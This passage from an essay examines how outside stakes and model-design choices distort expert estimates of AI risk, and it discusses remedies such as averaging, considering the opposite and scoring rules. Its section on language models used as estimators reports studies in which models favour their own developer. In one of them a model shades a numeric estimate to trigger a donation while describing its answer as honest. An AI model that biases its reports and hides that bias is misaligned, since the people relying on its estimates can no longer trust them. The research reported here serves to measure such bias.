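On the blog RealClimate, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt calls this evidence weak. He thinks the examples mainly show that scientists prefer things they can calculate. In its 2007 report, for instance, the IPCC left possible changes in the speed of the polar ice sheets out of its sea-level range because its models handled them badly. Schmidt adds that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. A colleague replied in the comments that such scientists are exceptions, and that anyone who makes such predictions risks ridicule and public attack. The forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right, because a preference for calculation and a fear of drama would both have produced low numbers.

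Understatement can be a value judgment too. If overestimates do nine times as much harm as underestimates, the formula gives the 10th percentile. An agency might reasonably choose a low figure if false alarms would make people ignore later warnings. But a scientist who chooses one to avoid mockery is weighing harm to himself, which is an outside stake. Likewise, a safety researcher who raises her estimate to protect the public is making a value judgment, but if she raises it by the same amount to protect her grant, she has a motivational bias.

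### Thresholds and models for AI

AI companies sometimes act because they can't rule out a danger. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the system gave significant help to people trying to make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't established that it did. Such a decision can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, as assumed above, a company should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger is over 10%, so it may well add them while believing that the system is probably safe.

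Outsiders can easily misread these decisions, because treating a system as dangerous does not by itself show that a company's experts think harm is likely. Unless the company publishes its probability estimate and its threshold separately, outsiders have no sound basis for drawing that conclusion, or for calling the experts alarmists if no harm occurs.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models used to set or enforce a risk threshold may need cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while models used to compare safeguards may need only a rough direction or a lower bound. Many current models may give lower bounds anyway, because they leave out scenarios. So the same estimate can be adequate for one purpose and misleading for another.

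A cautious estimate can mislead when someone mistakes it for a best guess. Suppose Eva's best guess is 50 attacks, but a modeller finds her cautious figure of 90 in a document about thresholds and enters that as her best guess. If each attack costs $1 million, a $70 million defence that would stop them all seems worth buying, although Eva expects only $50 million in damage. The regulator might still buy it as insurance, but he should know that he is paying $20 million more than the expected loss. If he also adds his usual margin, raising the 90 by the same proportion as Eva raised her best guess, he will plan for 162 attacks, although Eva thinks more than 100 are impossible.

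Modellers can prevent this by adding caution once, at the end. If they combine whole distributions, as in the ransomware study, a regulator who wants to be 95% safe can read off the 95th percentile of the total. In the illustration with five factors, the estimate would then be 40 times the median instead of 3,730 times. But the method works only if the experts' best guesses contain no hidden margins, so modellers should tell them in the instructions that someone else will add the caution later.

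## Can the choice of model tilt the result before anyone gives a number?

The people who build a risk model can tilt its result even if every expert gives an honest best guess with no hidden margin, because they decide beforehand what the experts will estimate. They choose which harms count, which scenarios to include, how many years to cover, what to compare the AI system with, how to divide an attack into steps, and whether to treat the steps as independent. Most of these choices have no single right answer, so a modeller who hopes for a high or low total can often pick the option that favours it and sincerely defend that choice.

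### One set of facts and two totals

In this invented example, Hugo works for a company that is about to release an AI system, and Iris works for a group that campaigns against it. They agree on all the facts. Criminals would carry out 100 attacks on hospitals a year without AI, they carry out 130 with the systems already on sale, and they will carry out 135 after the release. Each attack costs the hospital $1 million and does another $2 million of harm to patients.

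| Choice | Hugo | Iris | Iris's figure divided by Hugo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Systems already on sale (5 extra attacks a year) | No AI (35 extra attacks a year) | 7 |
| Harms counted | Hospitals' costs ($1 million an attack) | Hospitals' costs and harm to patients ($3 million) | 3 |
| Time horizon | One year | Five years | 5 |
| **Total** | **$5 million** | **$525 million** | **105** |

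Both totals are correct, but they measure different things. Hugo worked out how much the release will add to hospitals' costs in its first year, and Iris worked out how much harm AI of any kind will add over five years. A reader who saw both described as "the risk from the new system" would think Hugo and Iris disagreed about the danger.

Hugo can say that 30 of the 35 extra attacks will happen whether or not his company releases anything, which is a good reason to use his baseline for this decision. But if the company releases seven systems in a row and each adds five attacks, a report that compares each system with the one before will never show the full increase of 35. Murray and colleagues use a baseline like Iris's, which is becoming harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect AI to become part of attacks in ways outsiders can't see, so researchers may have to recruit people and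 test them with and without AI. Without such tests, modellers have more freedom to pick a baseline they like.

The choice of harms also depends partly on what modellers can measure. Murray and colleagues measure economic damage in US dollars in their cyberattack models, and they don't claim that their method suits harms that spread slowly through society, such as disruption of the job market. That limit is sensible for a model of cyberattacks, but it would be misleading if a company counted the wages its customers save as a benefit of AI and didn't count the workers' lost wages as a harm.

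A longer time horizon makes almost any danger look bigger. If a disaster has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the chance is 18% over 20 years and 40% over 50. Someone can quote the yearly figure to reassure people or the 50-year figure to alarm them. The longer forecast also assumes that the yearly chance won't change. Jackson and colleagues doubt that a model of one typical attack can represent even a single year, because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

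### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when some causes are missing. They showed one group of car mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches, including one for other problems. The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

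The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "other problems", but their figure for that category rose by only half as much as it should have. If the missing branches account for 40 cars in 100 and other problems for five, the figure for other problems should grow to 45. With an error of this size, it would grow only to 25, and the mechanics would spread the remaining 20 cars over the branches they could see.

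Expertise seems to reduce this error but not remove it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by an incomplete tree, but still didn't fully account for what was missing.

The error seems to be cognitive rather than motivational, since the mechanics had nothing to gain from a flat battery. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, and their results favour two. People find it harder to think of causes that the tree doesn't list, and when it is unclear where a cause belongs, they may put it under a listed branch instead of "other". But the person who draws the tree may well have a motive. A modeller who leaves out an embarrassing kind of attack can expect the experts to make up for only part of the omission, even if the questionnaire has a box for "all other attacks".

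AI risk models inevitably leave things out. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. Models are incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack methods. For scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, there are no past cases to show what a complete list would contain. Nobody has an objective rule for deciding when a set of scenarios is large enough.

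This is the judgment of a group of specialists, and nobody has measured how much risk the models leave out. Also, a partial total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. If a model covers a third of the risk but overestimates that third fivefold, its total will be too high.

Modellers often have innocent reasons for leaving scenarios out. Jackson and colleagues note that people tend to quantify what they have data on, even when something else matters more. Murray and colleagues model only the combinations of attacker, target and method that they consider most relevant. A modeller who hopes for a low total might sincerely consider an unusual and severe scenario irrelevant, while one who hopes for a high total might use the same scenario to represent many milder attacks of its class.

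### How finely to divide an attack

How a modeller divides up the possibilities can also move the experts' answers, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the listed events (the equalizing bias). *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated an earlier experiment on this effect and also found support for it, though it depended more on context than expected.

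Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a serious attack, but an expert starts by giving each option the same probability and moves only halfway towards that figure. If the options are "serious attack" and "no serious attack", she starts at 50% for a serious attack and ends at 30%. If the modeller divides serious attacks into those on hospitals and those on power stations, she starts at two-thirds for the two combined and ends at 38%, with the same evidence and the same honest intentions.

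Dividing a chain into more steps can have the opposite effect. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting through one stage of an attack, and the modeller divides that stage into four equally difficult steps. Each step should be given about 84%, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. An expert who is asked whether each step will succeed or fail, and who leans towards an even split between the two, might say 80%. That is only four points too low, but it reduces the estimate for the whole stage to 41%. With eight steps, each should be given about 92%, and an answer of 85% would reduce the estimate to 27%.

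A modeller could therefore lower the total by adding detail, which most reviewers would take as a sign of care. Some workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that detail can create a false impression of accuracy.

### Four steps at one in ten

Modellers also have to decide whether success at one step changes the chance of success at the next. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a typical criminal group has a probability of 0.1 of being able to carry out each one. If the steps are independent, the probability that a group can carry out all four is

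0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

But a group that can manage one step probably has skills that help with the others. If each later step has a probability of 0.5 once the earlier ones have succeeded, the result is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1.25%.

This is 125 times higher. The following table shows both cases for 10,000 invented groups.

| Groups able to carry out | If the steps are independent | If the steps are linked |
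|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Step 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Step 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Step 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 100 | 500 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 250 |
| All four steps | 1 | 125 |

An expert who gives each step a probability of 0.1 is exactly right in both cases. Checking the four answers against perfect records would reveal no error, because the top four rows are identical. Confidential interviews wouldn't help, since the expert has hidden nothing. The modeller makes the mistake by multiplying the four probabilities as if the steps were independent, and only information about groups that can do several steps would reveal it. Asking experts for conditional probabilities avoids this mistake.

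Varying the values of individual steps wouldn't reveal the problem. Doubling one to 0.2 raises the total only to 2 in 10,000. To reach 1.25% without changing the structure, all four would have to rise to about 0.33, which would look as if every expert had made a gross error.

Jackson and colleagues think modellers rarely justify the common assumption that parameters are independent. The usual reason for assuming it may be the work needed to estimate how parameters are linked. Five parameters form ten pairs that could be linked, and ten parameters form 45. Estimating the links also adds uncertain numbers, which may reduce accuracy more than they improve it. So the assumption alone is poor evidence that a modeller wanted a particular result, but a modeller who is happy with a low total has little reason to question it.

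Treating events as independent can also make a total too high. Suppose a group needs only one of four methods to work, and each has a 10% chance of working. If the methods are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 10%.

According to Jackson and colleagues, modellers' choices about structure are difficult to revisit. In the ransomware study, for example, changing the set of factors would have required new estimates from every expert. Modellers may also have seen the total by the time they consider such a change. They may then be more likely to search for a missing link between the steps if the total disappoints them than if they welcome it.

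### 71 teams with the same data

The invented examples show that a preference could guide a model's design. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to observe many people designing models for the same question. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 158 social scientists, in 71 teams, used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis, the participants said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models.

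Most of the estimated effects were close to zero, perhaps because all the teams had started by reproducing an earlier study that found no effect. Among the models from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% showed a statistically significant negative effect on support and 3.7% a significant positive one. For pro-immigration teams, the figures were 2.8% and 5.9%.

The average estimate was −0.019 for anti-immigration teams and 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, a small difference. The difference grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size, statistical skill and experience. That is like moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd.

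They traced much of the gap to five decisions:

- whether to merge attitudes to health, jobs and other programmes into one measure;
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by new arrivals;
- whether to use a type of statistical model that allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every country in the data;
- whether to include the survey from 2016.

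No single decision mattered much, but some combinations tended to give high estimates and others low ones. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average result of each combination and found that the teams' choices among them accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap, or 54% with another measure of the teams' views. These shares may be too high, because if only one team used a combination, its average is that team's own result.

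The original analysis of the experiment concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain their results. Borjas and Breznau object that it compared teams after adjusting for their design choices, even though a preference would affect the result through those choices. An analyst who adjusted for Hugo's and Iris's choices in the same way would find that their employers made no difference, because the choices account for the whole gap between their totals.

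Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the new result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They say that Borjas and Breznau's coding of the disciplines effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the theory. This can happen when a team is the only one in its category, because adjusting for the category then absorbs everything distinctive about that team. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, they found no significant effect in 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis they tried.

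Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. In their original article, they tried 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser test of significance than usual. Both sides tested dozens or hundreds of models, but their answers still depended on which models they thought reasonable to test.

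While this dispute continues, the evidence that researchers' views affect their results is weak. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration. The unadjusted difference is also small, so the conclusion depends on whether the adjustment for disciplines is right.

Even a firm correlation wouldn't prove that researchers' preferences influenced their choice of model. Their views weren't randomly assigned, and people who already believed that immigration weakens support for welfare might have opposed immigration for that reason. Borjas and Breznau partly addressed this by adjusting for whether researchers expected the hypothesis to be true, which made little difference. They couldn't see which models the teams had tried and discarded, so they don't know whether any preference was conscious. It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration would want. A reader of the blog post points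 out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

### When the maker pays for the trial

Medicine provides a much larger body of evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, with a margin of error from 19% to 37%, and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

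Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments, and they were better at concealing who received which treatment. Sponsors may influence earlier choices, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose. A trial can follow every rule and still favour a new drug if patients in the comparison group receive too little of the old one. Like Hugo, the sponsor would then gain from the baseline without anyone reporting a false number.

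Other explanations involve no bias in the design. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a drug works, and they may leave disappointing results unpublished. Sponsors aren't assigned to trials at random, so the review can't separate these causes. It does show that a set of studies can favour the sponsor while passing the usual checks, which is a reason to examine an AI company's choice of baseline and scenarios as closely as its probabilities.

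### What several models can show

AI risk models have no agreed structure, so Jackson and colleagues recommend building several with different assumptions and comparing their results. If the results are similar, they probably don't depend much on the assumptions that differ, and if they diverge, the modellers can look for the assumptions responsible.

Hugo and Iris could do this by swapping one choice at a time. Hugo's total rises from $5 million to $35 million with Iris's baseline, to $25 million with her time horizon, and to $15 million with her list of harms. They would learn that they disagree mainly about the baseline, and could discuss that instead of the number of attacks, on which they agree. Similarly, comparing a model with linked steps to one with independent steps would reveal the 125-fold difference that no check on the separate steps could find.

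Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different totals for yearly damage and still show that the same safeguard would prevent the most. This helps someone choosing between safeguards, but not a regulator who has set a limit of $100 million, since Hugo's total is far below the limit and Iris's is far above it.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share an assumption. Ten models that all treat the steps as independent could be wrong by a similar factor. The modellers may also share a preference. The immigration experiment had 31 pro-immigration teams and nine anti-immigration ones, so if the teams' views affected their results, a simple average would have leaned towards the larger group.

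The workshop's participants considered having a body like the IPCC compare AI risk models from independent groups. Jackson and colleagues expect such a body to face pressure from AI companies, which have strong commercial reasons to present the risks of their systems as low. They note that governments with an interest in low estimates have put similar pressure on the IPCC. If companies also supplied most of the models, the body could combine them fairly and still produce too low an estimate.

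## Why do remedies for cognitive bias leave motivational distortion in place?

Comparing several risk models can reveal a structure that favors one answer, but each model still needs estimates from experts. Most techniques for improving those estimates give the expert a better method, such as a clearer question or a wider search for evidence. This helps experts who want to be right, but those who want a particular answer can often still reach it with the better method.

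For example, Ben and Ana, two of the invented employees from earlier, both put the danger of their company's system at 2%, though they would say 10% if they had no stake. Ben sincerely believes his figure, but Ana doesn't believe hers.

### Training, ranges and feedback

Probability training teaches experts to use base rates, combine probabilities and watch for common errors. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016), randomly chosen volunteers in a forecasting tournament received about an hour of training. In each of four years, their accuracy scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters. Probably few of the volunteers had much to gain from a particular forecast. Ben could pass the same course and still find fault only with the evidence he dislikes. Ana already knows that her answer is wrong, so she doesn't need training to see the error.

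Other techniques aim at overprecision, which is partly why Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol. It asks experts for the extremes before the best guess and lets them state their own confidence in the range. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested that last feature on epidemiologists and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. When they asked for 80% ranges directly, 52% of the ranges contained the truth, compared with 68% when experts chose their own confidence level and the researchers converted the ranges to 80%.

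Analysts can also change which number they supply. In a fractile question, the analyst names a probability and the expert gives a value, as in "What number of attacks has a 75% chance of not being exceeded?" In a fixed-value question, the analyst names the value and asks for the probability, as in "How likely is it that there will be more than 200 attacks?" Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two experiments in which fixed-value questions produced less overconfidence.

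Neither technique moves an expert's best guess back to where it would be without a stake. Ben might widen his range from 1–4% to 0.5–8% and keep his best guess of 2%. A fixed-value question might even help an expert with a stake distort the estimate, because if one of the values is a regulator's limit, the expert can see which answer matters most.

Feedback on past estimates teaches people how sure they should be. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people sets of 200 questions and showed them their results after each set. Their calibration improved considerably, with almost all of the gain coming after the first round, but the skill carried over only partly to other kinds of question. Feedback also needs known outcomes, which forecasts of AI catastrophe lack. Massey and colleagues found that even football fans who saw outcomes every week were as biased towards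 their own teams at the end of the season as at the start.

### Counterexamples and smaller questions

An analyst who suspects that an expert remembers only striking cases can supply statistics or counterexamples, or ask the expert to think of some. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after they wrote down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. Writing down reasons in favour of the answer did not have this effect. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite work by Chapman and Johnson in which an anchor influenced people less after they looked for ways the quantity they were estimating differed from it.

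Ben can dismiss a counterexample as he does other unwelcome evidence. If the analyst mentions an attack that used a rival's system, he may reply that his company's safeguards are better, and he may be right. The technique works better when he has to come up with the counterexample himself, because he can't so easily dismiss it as somebody else's mistake.

Decomposition replaces one hard question with several easier ones. It corrects base-rate neglect, for example, because the analyst can ask for the base rate separately and then combine the answers. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt repeat MacGregor's advice to decompose a quantity only when experts are very unsure of it, to do so in more than one way, and to have several people estimate each part. They also recommend decomposition as a remedy for wishful thinking. That makes sense if some of the parts have good data, because Ben would find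 it hard to defend a low figure for something anyone can look up.

Decomposition can make a distortion worse when every part is a matter of judgment. Distortions in the same direction at each step compound, as in the example of the town's water supply, whereas a single overall estimate is distorted only once.

### The arithmetic of a panel

Anonymous rounds of estimates, such as those in the Delphi method, let experts correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most senior person in the room. They should help Ana if she reports 2% because she fears what her colleagues will think. But if she reports 2% to protect the value of her shares, anonymity gives her no reason to stop, because a low group average protects them whether or not her name is on her estimate.

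Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that discussion aimed at consensus may make a group more extreme, which can worsen its members' desirability biases. They describe a protocol from nuclear risk analysis that avoids this problem by averaging the experts' separate distributions without asking them to agree.

Averaging is the most powerful remedy for individual error, and a short formula shows its limit. Suppose each expert's estimate differs from the truth by a shift *s* that all of them share, plus a personal error with a standard deviation of σ that is independent of the others' errors. The expected squared error of the average of *n* experts is then

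s² + σ²/n.

Adding experts shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The table shows the square root as a typical error, with σ assumed to be 0.5. Errors are measured in natural logarithms, so a shift of 0.5 makes an estimate about 1.65 times too high or too low.

| Number of experts | Typical error with no shared shift | Typical error with a shared shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
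| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Going from one expert to 25 cuts the typical error by four-fifths when there is no shared shift, but by only a little more than a quarter, from 0.71 to 0.51, when there is one. With the shift, adding another 75 experts barely reduces the error further.

A large panel can also look more trustworthy than it is. A statistician would conclude from the spread of 25 answers that their average is probably within 0.2 of the truth, when it is about 0.5 away.

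The shared shift could also be cognitive, since a panel whose members had all read the same misleading report would produce the same table. That error may disappear when someone points out the flaw in the report, but a shift that comes from sharing an employer or supporting the same cause will remain after the meeting.

### Test questions without stakes

Some analysts give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. The best-known scheme is Roger Cooke's classical model. In a 2017 review of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one when they scored both on the questions used to set the weights. The advantage was smaller on questions held back for checking. Sometimes the weights make little difference, as when Lorenz and Fritz compared both kinds of average for a 2019 study of melting ice sheets and the medians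 for 2050 under high warming were close.

Test questions measure an expert's knowledge and calibration, usually on subjects in which the expert has no stake. An employee of an AI company gains nothing by misjudging how many banks reported a break-in five years ago, so she can answer such questions very well without revealing how she will judge her employer's system. The students in the Texas lawsuit experiment did not differ in any relevant way until they learned their roles, so no earlier quiz could have predicted which of them would guess high.

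Performance weights can even increase a distortion. Suppose two experts, Jonas and Kira, would both put a danger at 10% if neither had a stake. Kira has none and says 10%, but Jonas works for the company and says 4%. A simple average gives 7%. If Jonas did better on the test questions and gets three-quarters of the weight, the estimate falls to 5.5%.

### Seeing bias in other people

Warnings about bias work only if people apply them to themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked people how much they and the average American showed each of several biases. People generally rated themselves as less biased. In another of their studies, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of the tendency to do so. Most still said their ratings had been accurate or too modest.

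Pronin attributes the blind spot to people using different evidence to judge themselves and others. To find out whether they are biased, they look inward for a wish to reach a certain answer, but they can't detect an unconscious wish this way. They judge other people by their behaviour, so an employee who rates her company's product as safe looks biased whatever she was thinking. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that the blind spot was no smaller among people with greater cognitive ability.

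Ben may therefore fully agree with a warning and conclude that it applies to the safety researcher across the table, who may think the same about him.

### Remedies that sometimes work

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt say that all motivational biases are hard to correct, but they list techniques to counter each one. These techniques may help, though few have been tested on experts who have a lot at stake.

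One technique is the hypothetical bet. If an expert's median estimate is 50 attacks, she should be equally happy to bet on more than 50 or fewer than 50 for the same imaginary prize. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most experts strongly prefer one side and are then easily persuaded to move the median. The bet can correct the estimate of an expert who believes 80 and carelessly says 50, but it won't help if she has come to believe 50, or if she is determined to say 50, since she loses nothing by pretending to be indifferent.

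Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also recommend including experts with opposing views, which is the only way averaging can reduce a motivational shift. If 25 experts each have a distortion of 0.5, but some upward and others downward, the distortions at least partly cancel in the average.

| Lean too high | Lean too low | Shift left in the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
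| 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The distortions cancel only if the two sides are about equally numerous and equally distorted, and nobody can measure that beforehand. Whoever picks the panel also decides what counts as balance. Even so, a panel drawn from both sides is likely to be less distorted than one drawn from a single company.

Considering the opposite has the best experimental support. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) repeated the experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged two conflicting studies. People asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible were as biased as those given no such instruction. The researchers told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this group showed no such bias.

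The second instruction probably worked because it told people what to do. People who already feel objective can't act on a request to be objective, but they can imagine a different result. The lawsuit experiment supports this explanation, because listing the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap between the students' guesses by almost four-fifths, even though each student represented one side. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking people for many alternatives could increase a bias, apparently because alternatives that were hard to think of seemed unlikely.

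These experiments lasted about an hour, and the participants had little to lose by changing their minds. Considering the opposite may well help Ben, whose belief is sincere, but it can't help Ana because she already believes 10%.

Having to justify a judgment can reduce both cognitive bias and motivational distortion, but only under narrow conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people thought more carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to care about accuracy, be more interested in how they reached the judgment than in what it was, and have a legitimate reason for asking. People who knew the audience's view tended to move towards it, and people who had already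 committed themselves looked for ways to defend what they had said.

A manager who hopes for a release is the wrong audience for an employee's estimate, and making the employee more accountable to that manager could make the estimate worse. An outside reviewer who arranges in advance to examine the reasoning is much closer to the right audience. Ana would then have to invent an argument for 2% that a knowledgeable stranger would accept, which is harder than writing down a number.

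### Language models in place of experts

Replacing people with language models might seem to remove all outside stakes, since a model owns no shares and has no career to protect. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe considered this option, mainly because few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well, and their time is expensive.

Language models can be competent estimators. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of simulated experts to predict how well AI systems would do on three cybersecurity benchmarks. With the two strongest models they tried, the predictions were off by about five or six percentage points on average. In a repeat of the malware study by Murray and colleagues, estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from those of one human panel by five points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by almost 17 points.

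Researchers can also find and fix some of the models' cognitive errors. According to the briefing for the ransomware scenario, 30% of victims pay a ransom of about $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median.

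A distortion that favours a model's developer is harder to find that way. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies, which shouldn't affect the answer. Three of Anthropic's Claude models gave estimates 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was another. Two of OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates 1.2 points higher when the company was Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected their estimate.

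A model might reasonably have interpreted that question as being about the named company. Betley and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the question was whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models, and the company's name appeared only as a tag on a social media post. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave a probability about three points higher when the tag named Anthropic.

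Another of their experiments produced behavior much like motivated reasoning in people. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would receive money if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Across nine such questions, an unaffected model would land on the side that triggered the donation half the time. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did so about 90% of the time. In one case, the donation required a giraffe-spot estimate below 40 million. The model first assumed 450 spots per giraffe, for a total of 54 million, then cut the spots to 400, 350 and finally 300, which gave 36 million. Each figure was defensible, and the model described its answer as honest. Its reasoning contained no admission of bias, but the steady downward revision was visible.

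Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results don't rank developers fairly. A broader study, Finke and Casper's *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), gives a different order. It asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored their favouritism towards their own maker on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means total. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. That may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

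Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended this, caused it by accident or had no part in it. The cause matters less to a risk modeller than the pattern, because every copy of a model shares the same bias, while a human employee's bias affects one member of a panel.

Giving the copies different personalities doesn't solve the problem. When Lorenz and Fritz ran different expert personas on one model, the personas' estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points at first and only 0.5 after a round of feedback. When they ran the same persona on different models, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, and averaging their estimates leaves the model's own shift in place. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) found a similar pattern for social bias in *The Illusion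 of Debiasing*, where personas changed the tone of three models' answers but not the difference in how the models treated different groups.

Asking a model to be fair is about as unreliable as asking a person. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, told models which model they were, sometimes falsely, and had them rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a GPT-powered chatbot slightly safer than a Gemini-powered one. When told it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini-powered one safer by half a point on a seven-point scale. Across such tests, answers favoured the option linked to the assigned identity 65.6% of the time, and 64.9% of the time when the models were also instructed to be neutral and unbiased. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that telling a model which model it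 is can bias its answers, even when it has no financial or career interest in them.

Removing the name works better than letting the judge decide what a fair assessment requires. Betley and colleagues had AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI choose the best of several answers, all written by one model but labeled with the names of different models. When the agents were told to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment, the names stopped affecting Anthropic's agent but still affected OpenAI's. When they were told to load only the questions and answers, neither agent saw the names, and the effect disappeared for both.

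A risk modeller can likewise hide which company made the system being assessed, and can use models from several developers. Hiding the maker is harder for a particular new system, because a detailed description may reveal the maker. Jackson and colleagues also note that the models would all be estimating the danger of systems much like themselves, a circularity that mixing developers doesn't remove. They suggest combining simulated experts with human oversight, but this brings back people with stakes of their own.

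## Why can payment for accuracy not cancel an outside stake?

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend scoring rules, formulas that pay experts according to how well their probabilities match what happens, as a remedy for both wishful thinking and excessive caution. Such payments can make honest estimates the best strategy for an expert with no outside stake, but they have to outweigh any stake the expert does have, and for rare or distant events they seldom will.

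### Why honesty pays under the quadratic rule

Suppose Ana, the invented employee, has to give the probability of a serious AI-assisted attack next year, and she reports *q*. Under the quadratic (Brier) rule, she loses K × (1 − q)² if the attack happens and K × q² if it doesn't, where K sets the size of the penalty. With K at $1,000, a report of 20% costs her $640 if there is an attack and $40 if there isn't. The organisers can give her $1,000 upfront and subtract the penalty, so she never owes them money.

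If Ana believes the probability is *p*, her expected loss is

K × [p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²] = K × (q − p)² + K × p × (1 − p).

The last term reflects the uncertainty of the event, and her report cannot change it. The term before it is zero only when q = p, so she does best by reporting honestly.

A scoring rule is proper if no report earns the expert more on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee of $5 is also proper. Such a fee gives an expert no reason either to lie or to be accurate.

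### Adding a stake in the report

The proof assumes that Ana gains or loses nothing else. Suppose instead that a higher published estimate lowers the value of her shares, so that she loses B × q on top of the accuracy penalty. Leaving out the term she can't change, she now wants to minimise

K × (q − p)² + B × q.

The slope of this expression is 2K × (q − p) + B, which is zero when

q = p − B/(2K).

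If the formula gives a negative number, her best report is zero.

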